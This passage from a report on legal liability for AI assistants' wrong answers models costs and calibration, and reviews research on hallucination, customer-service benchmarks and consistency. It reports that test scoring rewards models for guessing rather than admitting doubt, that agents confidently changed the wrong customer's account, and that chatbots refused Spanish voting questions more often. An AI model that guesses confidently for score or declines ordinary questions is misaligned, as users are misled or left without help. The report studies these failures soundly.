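Deployers' best argument is that people would lose free and useful help if disclaimers did not prevent liability. Heller answered the enquiry as a courtesy, and a bank might well stop writing such letters if it risked paying £17,000 for one. A small shop might likewise remove an assistant that answers most customers' questions correctly at night.

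But a deployer that installs an assistant because customers will trust it, as the Hamm judges thought the clinic had, cannot reasonably disown its answers when customers rely on them. Schneier on Security argues that a company should not be able to choose which of its chatbot's statements to honour. It also discusses the AI purchasing agents that Visa and OpenAI plan to build, and asks why anyone would trust them if Visa took no responsibility for unwanted purchases. On this view, a disclaimer can make an assistant less useful, because people have less reason to act on its answers.

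Under section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code, American sales law already gives no effect to a disclaimer of an express warranty if it can't reasonably be reconciled with the words that created the warranty. Similarly, Blanchard and colleagues point out that a company that advertises its assistant as reliable may suppress the doubt that its own disclaimer is supposed to raise. Even if a shop doesn't charge customers to use its assistant, it saves the wages of the staff who would have answered and hopes that the customers will buy something.

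The argument about free help is much stronger for a charity whose assistant explains housing law to tenants. The charity did not write the law, sells nothing and may be unable to pay for mistakes. A clear notice that tenants should confirm the answer with an adviser, with a working telephone number, is close to Heller's disclaimer and should usually protect the charity. The same notice would be a poor excuse if the assistant gave a tenant the wrong date for her appointment with the charity.

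## What would a deployer do if wrong answers bound it?

If disclaimers no longer protected deployers from liability, a small charity might close its assistant, but a shop or an airline would have other options. Which one it chose would depend on how often the assistant is wrong, what a wrong answer costs, and how many misled people claim compensation. The simple model below is this report's own, and its figures are invented except for the damages in *Moffatt*.

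### When a firm answer pays

Let p be the chance that an answer is right, and B the amount the deployer saves by not passing the question to staff. L is the cost of honouring a wrong answer, and c is the share of misled people who claim. A firm answer saves B and costs (1 − p)cL on average, so it pays only if

B > (1 − p)cL, which means p > 1 − B/(cL).

Suppose an airline saves C$5 per question and pays C$650.88 each time a passenger misled by a wrong answer claims. If every misled passenger claims, a firm answer saves money on average only when it is more than 99.2% likely to be right. If one in ten claims, the threshold falls to 92.3%.

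The accuracy the shoe shop needs also depends on the remedy. If the shop saves £3 per question and every misled customer claims, it breaks even at 96.8% accuracy when it has to pay the expectation measure of £95, but at only 82.4% when it pays the reliance measure of £17. In that case the larger sum seems to make the shop too cautious, since each customer lost only £17. But few people would go to court over £17. If only 18% of misled customers claim, paying each of them £95 costs the shop about as much as paying £17 to every misled customer. This is a better argument for the expectation measure than the customer's disappointment, though the measure gives claimants a windfall, and more people will claim when the sum is larger.

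In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of liability, Shavell (2005) explains why people may sue too rarely. A victim compares her own loss with the cost of suing and ignores the care that her lawsuit would encourage. In one of his examples, an accident that does 100 of harm is certain to happen unless the injurer spends 1 on care, which cuts the risk to 1%. If suing costs 200, the victim will not sue, so the injurer has no reason to take care.

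The model also assumes that staff never make mistakes. If they were wrong 1% of the time and their errors cost as much as the assistant's, the airline's threshold would fall from 99.2% to 98.2%.

### Test, check, decline or withdraw

Suppose the airline's assistant receives 100,000 questions a year. It answers 90,000 routine ones with 99.8% accuracy and 10,000 hard ones with 90% accuracy, and everyone it misleads makes a claim. Its overall accuracy is 98.8%, just below the threshold, and the airline loses about C$268,000 a year. If the airline cannot tell the hard questions from the routine ones, it should withdraw the assistant.

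If the assistant can tell hard questions from routine ones, the airline should have it pass the hard ones to staff. The airline then gains about C$333,000 a year from the routine ones, and most passengers still get an instant answer. Under a binding rule, the airline can therefore keep an assistant that recognises its doubtful answers, even where it would shut down an equally accurate one that doesn't.

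Suppose the airline could raise its accuracy on the hard questions to 99.5% by spending C$50,000 a year on extra tests. Each hard answer would then earn it C$1.75, or about C$17,500 a year in total, which is less than the tests cost. A larger airline with 100,000 hard questions a year would earn about C$175,000, so it would profit from the tests. A binding rule would therefore tend to make large deployers test more and small ones decline more questions.

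The deployer could also have an employee approve each hard answer before the customer sees it. If checking a draft costs C$2 and answering from scratch costs C$5, this saves money only if the employee catches more than 95% of the errors. Someone who reads hundreds of mostly correct drafts would struggle to catch that many, and the official in *Pintarich* did not read his letter.

Making answers binding could also change which mistakes the assistant makes. People rarely discover that an answer was too strict, and they recover nothing for it under the expectation measure, as in the Cursor case. A deployer that is unsure of a rule therefore gains by having its assistant state the less generous version. To prevent this, the law would have to require compensation for people who gave up rights because of a false answer, and someone would have to look for such answers in the logs.

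### Care and the amount of use

The model so far assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, the deployer would pay only if it took too little care. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared how the two rules affect behaviour, and his later survey sets out the argument formally. The best level of care minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. Both rules can lead an injurer to choose that level, but negligence does so only if the courts set the standard correctly.

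The table applies this to the airline, with four levels of testing and a loss of C$650.88 for each wrong answer. All amounts are in Canadian dollars per answer. The negligence column assumes that courts require thorough testing.

| Testing | Cost of testing | Wrong answers | Passengers' expected loss | Airline pays under strict liability | Airline pays under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
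| None | 0 | 2% | 13.02 | 13.02 | 13.02 |
| Basic | 1 | 0.8% | 5.21 | 6.21 | 6.21 |
| Thorough | 3 | 0.4% | 2.60 | 5.60 | 3.00 |
| Exhaustive | 6 | 0.3% | 1.95 | 7.95 | 6.00 |

Thorough testing is the cheapest option for the airline under either rule, but the choice of rule affects whether it runs the assistant at all. Each answer saves C$5 of staff time. Under negligence, each answer costs the airline C$3, so it keeps the assistant and passengers bear the remaining C$2.60 of harm. Under strict liability, the airline's cost rises to C$5.60, so it switches to staff. Shavell shows that, in general, a negligence rule leads injurers to engage in a risky activity too much, because a careful injurer does not pay for the harm that remains.

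That result may not fully apply to assistants, because Shavell assumes the injurer and the victim are strangers. An airline's passengers also benefit from its assistant's answers. If an instant answer at midnight is worth C$1 to a passenger, the assistant provides C$6 of value for a total cost of C$5.60 and should stay in service. The strictly liable airline would still shut it down unless the better service brought in enough extra sales.

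Strict liability has a clearer advantage when a court cannot tell how careful the deployer was. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror. The equivalent for an assistant might be how soon the deployer repeats its tests after the supplier updates the model. A court applying a negligence rule will probably overlook such details, but a strictly liable deployer has a reason to attend to them because it pays for the resulting errors. Under strict liability, the court also does not have to decide how much testing was enough, which the tribunal in *Moffatt* had almost no evidence to judge.

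If the deployer always pays, a customer has no reason to check a doubtful answer. Shavell's solution is a defence of contributory negligence, under which the customer loses her claim if she failed to take reasonable care. A court would then have to decide what a sensible customer checks, which makes strict liability less simple to apply.

### Would the assistant be honest about its doubts?

A deployer can change how sure its assistant sounds without changing how often it is right. A binding rule's effect on honesty therefore depends on how the rule treats hedged answers.

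If only firm statements bound the airline, it could have its assistant say "usually". That might save C$4.50 per question rather than C$5, because a few passengers would still telephone. When the assistant is 99.5% sure, a firm answer saves C$1.75 after expected claims, while "usually" saves the full C$4.50. The airline would prefer a firm answer only when the assistant was more than 99.9% sure. Passengers would then read "usually" whether the assistant was 99.5% sure or 60% sure, so they couldn't use the word to judge how likely an answer was to be right.

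The opposite problem arises if every wrong answer costs the airline the same amount, however the assistant words it. Hedging no longer protects the airline, and confident wording persuades more passengers not to telephone. Suppose that stating confidence q earns the airline gq, where g is C$5. The airline would then claim near-certainty every time, because saying 99% instead of 70% earns an extra C$1.45 and adds nothing to the cost of being wrong.

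A payment that rises with stated confidence can remove both temptations. Suppose the deployer pays −g ln(1 − q) whenever an answer is wrong, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the true chance of being right is p, its average gain is

gq + (1 − p)g ln(1 − q).

The derivative with respect to q, g − g(1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero when q = p. The second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum, and the deployer does best by stating its true confidence.

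| Stated confidence | Payment if wrong | With g = C$5 | Average gain if the confidence is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69g | C$3.47 | C$0.77 |
| 90% | 2.30g | C$11.51 | C$3.35 |
| 99% | 4.61g | C$23.03 | C$4.72 |

If the airline is 90% sure but claims 99%, its average gain falls from C$3.35 to C$2.65. If it claims 50%, its gain falls to C$2.15. The airline also earns more as its answers become more accurate (last column), so the payment encourages better answers as well as honest claims about confidence.

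No court could apply this formula directly. Courts base compensation on what the claimant lost or expected, but g is the deployer's gain from sounding confident, which varies by question and which a court cannot observe. A passenger who lost C$650.88 because of an answer given at 99% confidence would receive C$23.03. The formula also requires the deployer to pay for every wrong answer, including those nobody complained about. If only one in ten came to light, that payment would have to rise to about C$230. At 100% confidence, the payment is infinite. Most assistants state no percentage, so a judge would have to decide what number "usually" stands for.

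A regulator that sampled an assistant's logs could come closer, and developers can use similar penalties for confident errors when they train a model. Courts can still follow the general idea by imposing more liability for a confident error than for a tentative one, without letting vague wording remove liability completely. They already do some of this when they ask how far a reasonable person would have relied on the answer.

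### Airlines that had to honour mistaken fares

American airlines have been subject to a rule much like the strict one in the model. In April 2011 the government banned them from raising the price of a ticket after purchase. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Enforcement Policy Regarding Mistaken Fares*, officials explained in 2012 that the ban also covered fares published by mistake, once the customer had paid and received confirmation. Airlines also could not reserve the right to cancel such tickets in their conditions, because the department considered such a term unfair and deceptive.

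The airlines therefore could not hedge, and they could hardly stop selling tickets online. The model predicts that they would take more care. It is impossible to tell whether they did, because the department gave no figures on errors before and after the ban. The department did report that some mistaken fares still occurred and that it had generally made airlines honour them.

Customers responded more visibly. News of mistaken fares spread through travel websites and blogs so quickly that an airline could sell thousands of tickets before correcting a fare. In February 2015 people found very low fares on United Airlines' Danish website. They had to give Denmark as their billing country to buy them, and some lied to do so. The department let United cancel the tickets because it had not marketed the fares to consumers in the United States. In the model only misled people claim, but this error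 attracted buyers who knew the fare was a mistake.

On 8 May 2015 the department announced that it would stop enforcing the ban in cases of mistaken fares if the airline proved the mistake, refunded the ticket and repaid reasonable expenses the customer could document, such as a non-refundable hotel booking. In effect it moved from the expectation measure to the reliance measure. Suppose 2,000 people buy a $1,000 ticket for $100. Honouring the tickets costs the airline up to $1.8 million in lost revenue. If 200 of the buyers have each spent $300 on hotels, the airline pays $60,000 under the 2015 policy, on top of the refunds.

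The policy was meant to be temporary, but the U.S. Department of Transportation still lists it among its guidance. It is a sensible model for errors that spread quickly, because it removes the profit from hunting for them without requiring an inquiry into what each buyer knew, as the Singapore printer case did. It suits private chatbot answers less well, because few strangers can exploit an answer given to one customer, and a customer who gave up a real opportunity because of that answer has no receipt for what she lost.

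### Did HMRC become more guarded?

The US Supreme Court majority in *Richmond* feared that public bodies would give less advice if their mistakes could cost them money. HMRC's guidance on tax residence offers a rough test, because HMRC replaced its booklet IR20 with HMRC6 while Robert Gaines-Cooper and others were trying to hold it to IR20.

| | IR20 | HMRC6, first version (2009) | HMRC6, revised December 2010 |
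|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | "Not binding in law" | "No legal force", and not a statement of practice | HMRC's "application and interpretation" of the law |
| Leaving Britain for good | Non-resident after a full tax year away, with limited visits and evidence of the move or a settled purpose | Counting days was no longer enough | A "definite break" was necessary, and any remaining ties had to fit it |
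| Full-time work abroad | Fixed limits on visits | Much the same limits | Much the same limits |

IR20 already had a disclaimer, but its main text was firm. HMRC's *Residents and non-residents* (2009), the last version of the booklet, classed a person working full-time abroad as non-resident if the job and the absence lasted at least a whole tax year and visits to Britain stayed within the six-month and 91-day limits at issue in *Gaines-Cooper*.

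Kessler (2009), in *Shine a light*, points out that HMRC published the replacement only six days before it took effect. McLaughlin (2011), in *HMRC Guidance*, quotes its disclaimer and asks what use the booklet was if it did not even set out HMRC's practice. Vaines (2009), in *Taxing matters*, found the booklet similar to IR20 but with so many disclaimers that it resembled "a letter of engagement", which sets out a professional's terms for a client. He was also surprised that it did not mention the distinct break with Britain that HMRC was insisting on in recent cases.

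So the first version was more guarded, as the model predicts, but the next revision fits that prediction less well. In February 2010 the Court of Appeal held that IR20 had given assurances, which HMRC could withdraw only for the future. In a VAT dispute the same year, a tax tribunal decided that a "health warning" in HMRC's manuals helped to prevent a legitimate expectation. HMRC therefore had good reason to keep its disclaimers, yet it removed the statement that HMRC6 had no legal force. Taxation's *'Change of tone' for new version of HMRC6* (2011) quotes an accountant who thought HMRC was now trying to present its own interpretation of the law as definitive.

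HMRC's guidance on leaving Britain did not become simple again. *Residence, domicile and the remittance basis* (2011), a later version of HMRC6, made leaving depend on family, social, business and property ties, and HMRC warned that the decision "might not be straightforward". This was vaguer than IR20 but more accurate, since the law did require a distinct break. The section on full-time work abroad kept its fixed limits, partly because, as Tax Journal reported, HMRC was still discussing this with advisers.

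The litigation's effect is hard to isolate because Parliament had changed the residence rules in 2008 and HMRC had already admitted that IR20 needed replacing. The episode does show that a cautious answer can be honest when the law is uncertain. A lasting improvement required a clearer law, which Wallace (2009) had called long overdue in *Counting days is not enough*. Parliament introduced a statutory residence test for the 2013–14 tax year.

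### Passing the cost to vendors and insurers

A deployer may not bear the whole cost of a wrong answer, because its contract with the assistant's vendor might include an indemnity, a promise to reimburse it for claims. If the vendor repays 90% of each claim, the airline's threshold falls from 99.2% to 92.3%, the same as if only one passenger in ten claimed.

The vendor then has a stronger reason to improve the model, but it does not write the airline's refund policy or decide which questions the assistant may answer. Ideally, the vendor would pay for errors that come from the model and the airline for errors in its documents, but the cause is often unclear from the logs. A sensible compromise is to leave each side with enough of the cost to give it a reason to prevent errors. An indemnity also usually has limits. A cap of C$20,000 would cover only 30 claims the size of Moffatt's.

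Vendors have an interest in leaving the risk with deployers. In *When Your AI Calls The Insurer’s AI, Who Owns The Mistake?*, Hinton (2026) describes how an airline emailed him details of one new flight while its app showed another. An employee declined responsibility because "AI sends those emails". Amrish Singh, whose company supplies AI agents to insurers, told Hinton that the AI was working for the airline, so the mistake should fall under the airline's errors and omissions risk. Errors and omissions insurance covers financial losses a business causes through mistakes in its services.

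Insurance need not weaken the incentive to take care. Shavell shows that a fully insured deployer still chooses the best level of care if the insurer can observe it and set the premium accordingly. In the testing table, an airline would pay a premium of C$2.60 per answer if it tested thoroughly and C$13.02 if it did not test, so testing would still be worth its C$3 cost. If the insurer could not tell whether the airline tested and charged C$2.60 either way, the airline would save C$3 by not testing. Insurers usually respond to this problem, called moral hazard, by leaving part of the loss with the policyholder. If a policy made the airline pay the first C$1,000 of each claim, the airline would bear all of a claim like Moffatt's.

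Many insurers are now trying to avoid AI risks. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition broad enough to include almost any chatbot built on a language model. But Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) explains that the exclusions concern bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. They could matter to a company whose AI defames someone, but much less to one whose assistant wrongly promises a refund, because general liability insurance would not normally cover that purely financial loss anyway.

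An exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025 matters more here, because it removes cover for the use of AI to create or send communications from errors and omissions policies, among others. In July 2026 nobody yet knew how widely insurers would adopt such terms, but by November Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that AI exclusions were spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions policies, and that most businesses had not checked their cover. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a warning that policies that do not mention AI could also lead to disputes. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* adds that cover may depend on how the claimant words her claim, and that one incident can fall into gaps between several policies.

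Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI mistakes:

- Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025) describes a policy from several insurers at Lloyd's that pays damages and legal costs when an AI tool underperforms. According to The Decoder's *Lloyd’s insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*, it would have covered Air Canada only if the chatbot had performed far below expectations.
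- Cowbell launched a policy in November 2026 for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, lists inaccurate outputs among the events that trigger it.
- Harbor, a start-up in San Francisco, plans to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

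These designs should affect deployers' care differently. If an assistant was 95% accurate when the Lloyd's cover began and stayed at 95%, the deployer would still pay for the assistant's ordinary errors. The policy would mainly cover a sudden decline, so the deployer would keep most of its reason to improve the assistant. Cowbell's broader trigger could weaken that reason unless Cowbell checks how its customers use AI or makes them bear part of each loss. Harbor's plan comes closest to the case where Shavell finds no loss of care, because an insurer that watches the agent can see how carefully the business runs it.

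For small firms, having no insurance may be worse than having too much. If an assistant gives 2,000 people the same false answer and each claim costs C$650.88, the total is about C$1.3 million. A business with C$100,000 cannot pay that, so most claimants recover little, and the threat of larger claims gives its owner no further reason to be careful. An insurer that would have to pay the rest has a strong reason to test the assistant before selling the policy.

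## How well can AI assistants tell when they are likely to be wrong?

Under a binding rule, the airline in the last section could keep its assistant only if the assistant passed doubtful questions to staff. The assistant's confidence would therefore need to be a good indication of which answers are wrong. Researchers have made progress in training models to admit doubt, but the results so far are well short of what the airline would need for its hard questions. Simple questions are more promising because current models get so many of them right that spotting the errors matters less.

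### Measuring confidence against accuracy

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to have it state a percentage with each answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, assess these percentages with three measures:

- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.9² = 0.81, so lower is better.
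- Expected calibration error sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Lower is again better.
- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

Suppose three assistants each answer ten questions and get eight right.

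| Assistant's stated confidence | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every answer | 0.16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 99% for every answer | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| 95% for the eight right answers, 20% for the two wrong ones | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1 |

The first assistant is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence never varies, so the airline can't use it to tell which answers are likely to be wrong. The third is less well calibrated, but the airline would much prefer it because sending every answer below 50% confidence to staff would remove both errors. A fall in calibration error therefore doesn't show that an assistant has become better at spotting its own mistakes.

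### Why models learn to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) largely blame hallucinations on the way developers test models. The team, most of whom worked at OpenAI, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Some factual errors are hard to avoid when a model first learns from text. For example, nothing about a person predicts their birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at that stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right then scores higher on average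 than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests the team reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds the target and otherwise decline. An error costs one point at a target of 50%, three at 75% and nine at 90%. (The paper gives two points for 75%, which doesn't match its own formula.)

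A binding rule would impose much the same penalty in money. For the airline, a right answer saves C$5 and a wrong one costs a net C$645.88, about 129 times as much. The formula gives that penalty for a target of 99.2%, the airline's break-even accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues explain why test scores reward guessing, but they do not measure how much guessing the scores cause. Some newer tests are stricter about made-up content. In a test of legal work run by Artificial Analysis, a document with a material hallucination scores zero, even if it meets every other criterion. But declining the task presumably scores zero too, so an unsure model still does no worse by guessing.

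### Training a model to admit doubt

Ordinary training gives a model one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues subtracted the Brier score from that reward, so a right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99 points and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence loses only 0.01. A model that states its true chance of being right, p, scores p² on average, so the reward favours better answers as well as accurate confidence. Some other penalties, such as the common logarithmic one, lack this property. Under that penalty, a model can score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, at 0% confidence, than by making a reasonable attempt.

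The team trained a small model on questions that each came with two paragraphs needed for the answer and several irrelevant ones. In two-thirds of cases they removed one or both of the useful paragraphs, as might happen if a shop's search missed the page on footwear. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets on subjects such as mathematics, science and obscure facts.

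| | Ordinary training | Calibration in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Similar questions: accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Similar questions: calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Similar questions: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Unfamiliar questions: accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Unfamiliar questions: calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Unfamiliar questions: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The new reward almost completely fixed calibration on similar questions, with little loss of accuracy. But the AUROC was 0.69, so a wrong answer still had higher confidence than a right one in nearly a third of comparisons.

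Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, built on this method by also having the model rate its confidence in its reasoning. They penalised confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. They trained models on mathematics and tested them on other subjects. With one model, calibration error on those subjects fell from 0.22 under Damani and colleagues' method to 0.17, and AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69. With an older model, calibration error fell from 0.20 to 0.16, but AUROC stayed at 0.54, barely better than guessing. The older model became more like the first assistant in the invented example, whose stated confidence matches its average accuracy but doesn't show which answers are wrong.

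He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained models on the kind of target that Kalai and colleagues proposed. An earlier team had tried this and found that the model behaved the same whatever the target. He and colleagues traced the failure to a routine training step that compares several answers to the same question and divides their rewards by how widely those rewards vary. If a group contains only right and wrong answers, this division cancels out the size of the penalty, so errors count no more at a 90% target than at a 50% target. He and colleagues removed the step and gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets, where huge penalties would have made training unstable.

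When the researchers raised the accuracy target from 10% to 90%, their small model declined 49% of questions instead of 19%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 68% to 81%, still nine points below the target. A larger model missed its targets by an average of 0.1 percentage points across all questions combined, but by 37 points on a set of obscure facts. The researchers trained with targets of up to 90% and tested with targets of up to 95%, so the airline's 99.2% is higher than any target they tried.

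The airline's assistant answers 9,000 hard questions correctly and 1,000 incorrectly each year. Suppose it needlessly passes a tenth of the right answers to staff and gives the other 8,100 itself. To reach 99.2% accuracy, it can give only about 63 wrong answers, so it has to catch 94% of its errors. A yes-or-no flag that achieved this would have an AUROC of about 0.92. Lee and Lee's best result was 0.83 on mathematics and 0.69 on unfamiliar subjects. All three teams worked with models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may well do better, but the airline would need evidence of that before it relied on the assistant to flag its own likely errors.

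### Following a company's rules

The tau-bench family of tests comes closer to customer service. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), each task includes a customer with a history and a goal, a database of accounts or orders, and a set of company rules. A second language model plays the customer, and the assistant has to solve the problem without breaking the rules.

The best listed scores vary widely by industry. The telecoms and retail figures come from LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* and *Tau2 Retail*, and the airline figure comes from OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, which OpenRouter uses mainly to compare the companies that host models.

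| Simulated business | Best listed score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms support | 99.3% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Retail | 91.9% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Airline | 80.0% | GPT-5.1 |
| Banking | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max |

The first three scores come from models that newer ones have surpassed, so they probably understate the performance a deployer can now buy. Banking scores have risen quickly. Sierra, the company behind the tests, earlier reported about 63 percentage points of room for improvement in banking, which implies that the best score was then around 37%. It described the remaining weaknesses as calibration problems and contrasted one model's "more eager behavior" with its successor's tighter calibration.

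The gap is probably partly because the original tests put the company's whole policy in the assistant's instructions, while the banking assistant has to search hundreds of documents. A shop with a short returns policy could put all of it in the instructions, but that would not be enough for a bank, whose procedures are also more complicated.

Shi and colleagues found that, when models had to search for the information, the best single-attempt score on the banking tasks was 25.5%, and no model completed more than 13.4% of the tasks in all four attempts. If every task had been equally difficult, a model with a 25.5% chance of success each time would have completed only 0.4% of them four times running. The models must therefore have handled some tasks dependably and others hardly ever. A deployer can find the tasks a model handles dependably by testing, and does not need the model to recognise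 them.

The tests themselves have faults. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts them for Japanese, points out that tau-bench's way of combining scores inflates some models' scores, and that it still contains tasks that nobody could solve or that have no single correct outcome. Those tasks make assistants look worse than they are. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, though these faults are unlikely to explain the gap between telecoms and banking.

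### Right once or right every time

A deployer that honours its assistant's answers needs the assistant to be right for every customer, however they word the question. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google measured this kind of consistency in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 groups of four closely related versions, and asked each of 18 models every question six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, for a total of 16 right answers.

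The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but were consistently right on an average of only 85.8% of groups of questions. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%. A shop should expect better results on routine questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, and about 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The nine best models were consistently right on 83% to 97% of groups without images. Individual volunteers got 90.8% of the original questions right, so a deployer should compare its assistant with staff who also make mistakes.

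The errors were hard to predict from answers to similar questions. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any error had errors in only one of the four versions. If a manager asks "Can I return worn shoes after 40 days?" and gets the right answer, the assistant may still get it wrong when a customer writes "I've had these trainers six weeks, is that too late?"

As a safeguard, the assistant could answer each question several times and call a member of staff if the answers disagree. This would catch errors that the assistant makes only some of the time. But across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, which repetition cannot reveal. Checking with a different model would help less than expected, because models often failed on the same version of a question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18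 models failed on the same version.

Only 4% of the models' wrong responses avoided giving a definite answer. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's, according to a language model that classified the responses. Kelly and colleagues did not count how often the models hedged when they were right, so Anthropic's models might be better at recognising when they are likely to be wrong, or they might just be more cautious in general. The instructions offered no reward for declining to answer, which Kalai and colleagues would expect to encourage guessing.

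### What correct documents can and cannot fix

Retrieval reduces a model's need to guess. A model given the right page does not have to remember a returns period, and the models in He and colleagues' study did worst on obscure facts. In 2024, Stanford University researchers found that commercial legal research tools with retrieval still gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of test questions. Those tools ran on models that are now obsolete, so the figures are only of historical interest. Later tests help explain why errors remain.

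An AI assistant may not be able to tell that it is wrong when a search returns incomplete results. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) added a second customer to some tau-bench tasks, but the standard search tool did not show the assistant both records. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both recent models, changed the wrong customer's account. A tool that returned complete results eliminated these errors. Without it, the models saw nothing to suggest that a second customer existed, so extra reasoning had little information to work with, and even a well-calibrated model could make the same mistake with high confidence.

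A model can also detect that a search has found nothing conclusive and guess anyway. Kalai and colleagues point out that retrieval does not change how tests are scored, so a model trained to do well on them still gains by guessing when a search is inconclusive.

A model can still misapply the right documents. In the simulated bank, supplying every necessary document removed only about a fifth of the failures. Kelly and colleagues report that in 8% of wrong responses, the model answered a familiar version of the question and ignored a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Such errors are a particular danger for a shop whose rule on worn shoes differs from most shops' rules.

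In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good reports on how seven chatbots and AI search tools answered questions about voting before the US midterm elections. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

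Anthropic questioned Claude's result, saying that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a story for the broadcaster NPR. The nonprofit replied that it found comparable results on the web version. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on another study in September, in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated.

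These were general-purpose tools that drew on news sites, campaign pages and social media. An election office's own assistant, limited to current official pages, should do better. But an office that left last year's deadlines on its website would have part of the same problem, because an outdated page can match a question as well as a current one.

The nonprofit also found that 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. If a binding rule encourages assistants to decline more often, Spanish speakers could lose more help than English speakers. A deployer should therefore compare how often its assistant declines in each language, as well as how often it is wrong.

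### Which answers could a deployer afford to honour?

The safest answers for a deployer to honour are short facts that rarely change and appear in one place, such as a returns period, a baggage allowance or the documents needed for a permit. The deployer can put the whole rule in the assistant's instructions and test many ways of asking about it. Questions that depend on a few facts about the customer are riskier but manageable if the assistant asks for those facts every time. Answers about a disputed bank payment are a poor choice to honour, because the dispute may involve many documents, several changes to the customer's account and records that the assistant can't see.

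Sorting questions by topic has a practical advantage over relying on the model's confidence, because the assistant does not have to recognise that a particular answer is doubtful. The airline can send every question about bereavement fares to staff, for example. The model's confidence can then serve as a second check on the topics the assistant is allowed to answer, where even a modest ability to spot errors is useful.

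The deployer also needs enough tests to justify its choice. To be 95% sure that its assistant's accuracy on a topic is above the break-even point, the airline would need the assistant to answer about 390 varied test questions without an error. The shoe shop would need 94 if it had to pay the expectation measure, because its errors cost less. These numbers hold only if the test questions are a fair sample of what customers will ask, and the deployer would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model or the documents.

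That assumption is the hardest to satisfy. A simulated customer works from a written goal, while a real one may leave out the important fact, ask two questions at once or misremember what she bought. A deployer can reduce the problem by drawing its tests from past conversations and having staff check a random sample of new ones. Outsiders can rarely do the same, because deployers seldom publish their assistants' error rates. The British government disclosed that GOV.UK Chat's first pilot was not accurate enough, but a customer will usually find no figure for how often her airline's assistant misstates its refund rules.

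## Which rules have been adopted or proposed, and how do they compare?

Recent statutes on AI mostly settle whose statement an assistant's answer is, and leave the remedy to older law. Courts, standards bodies and commentators have gone further. Their positions, together with a model borrowed from advance rulings, give five rules to compare:

1. Employee rule: the deployer is bound as if an employee had given the answer.
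2. Reliance rule: the deployer pays what the person lost by acting on the answer, and no more.
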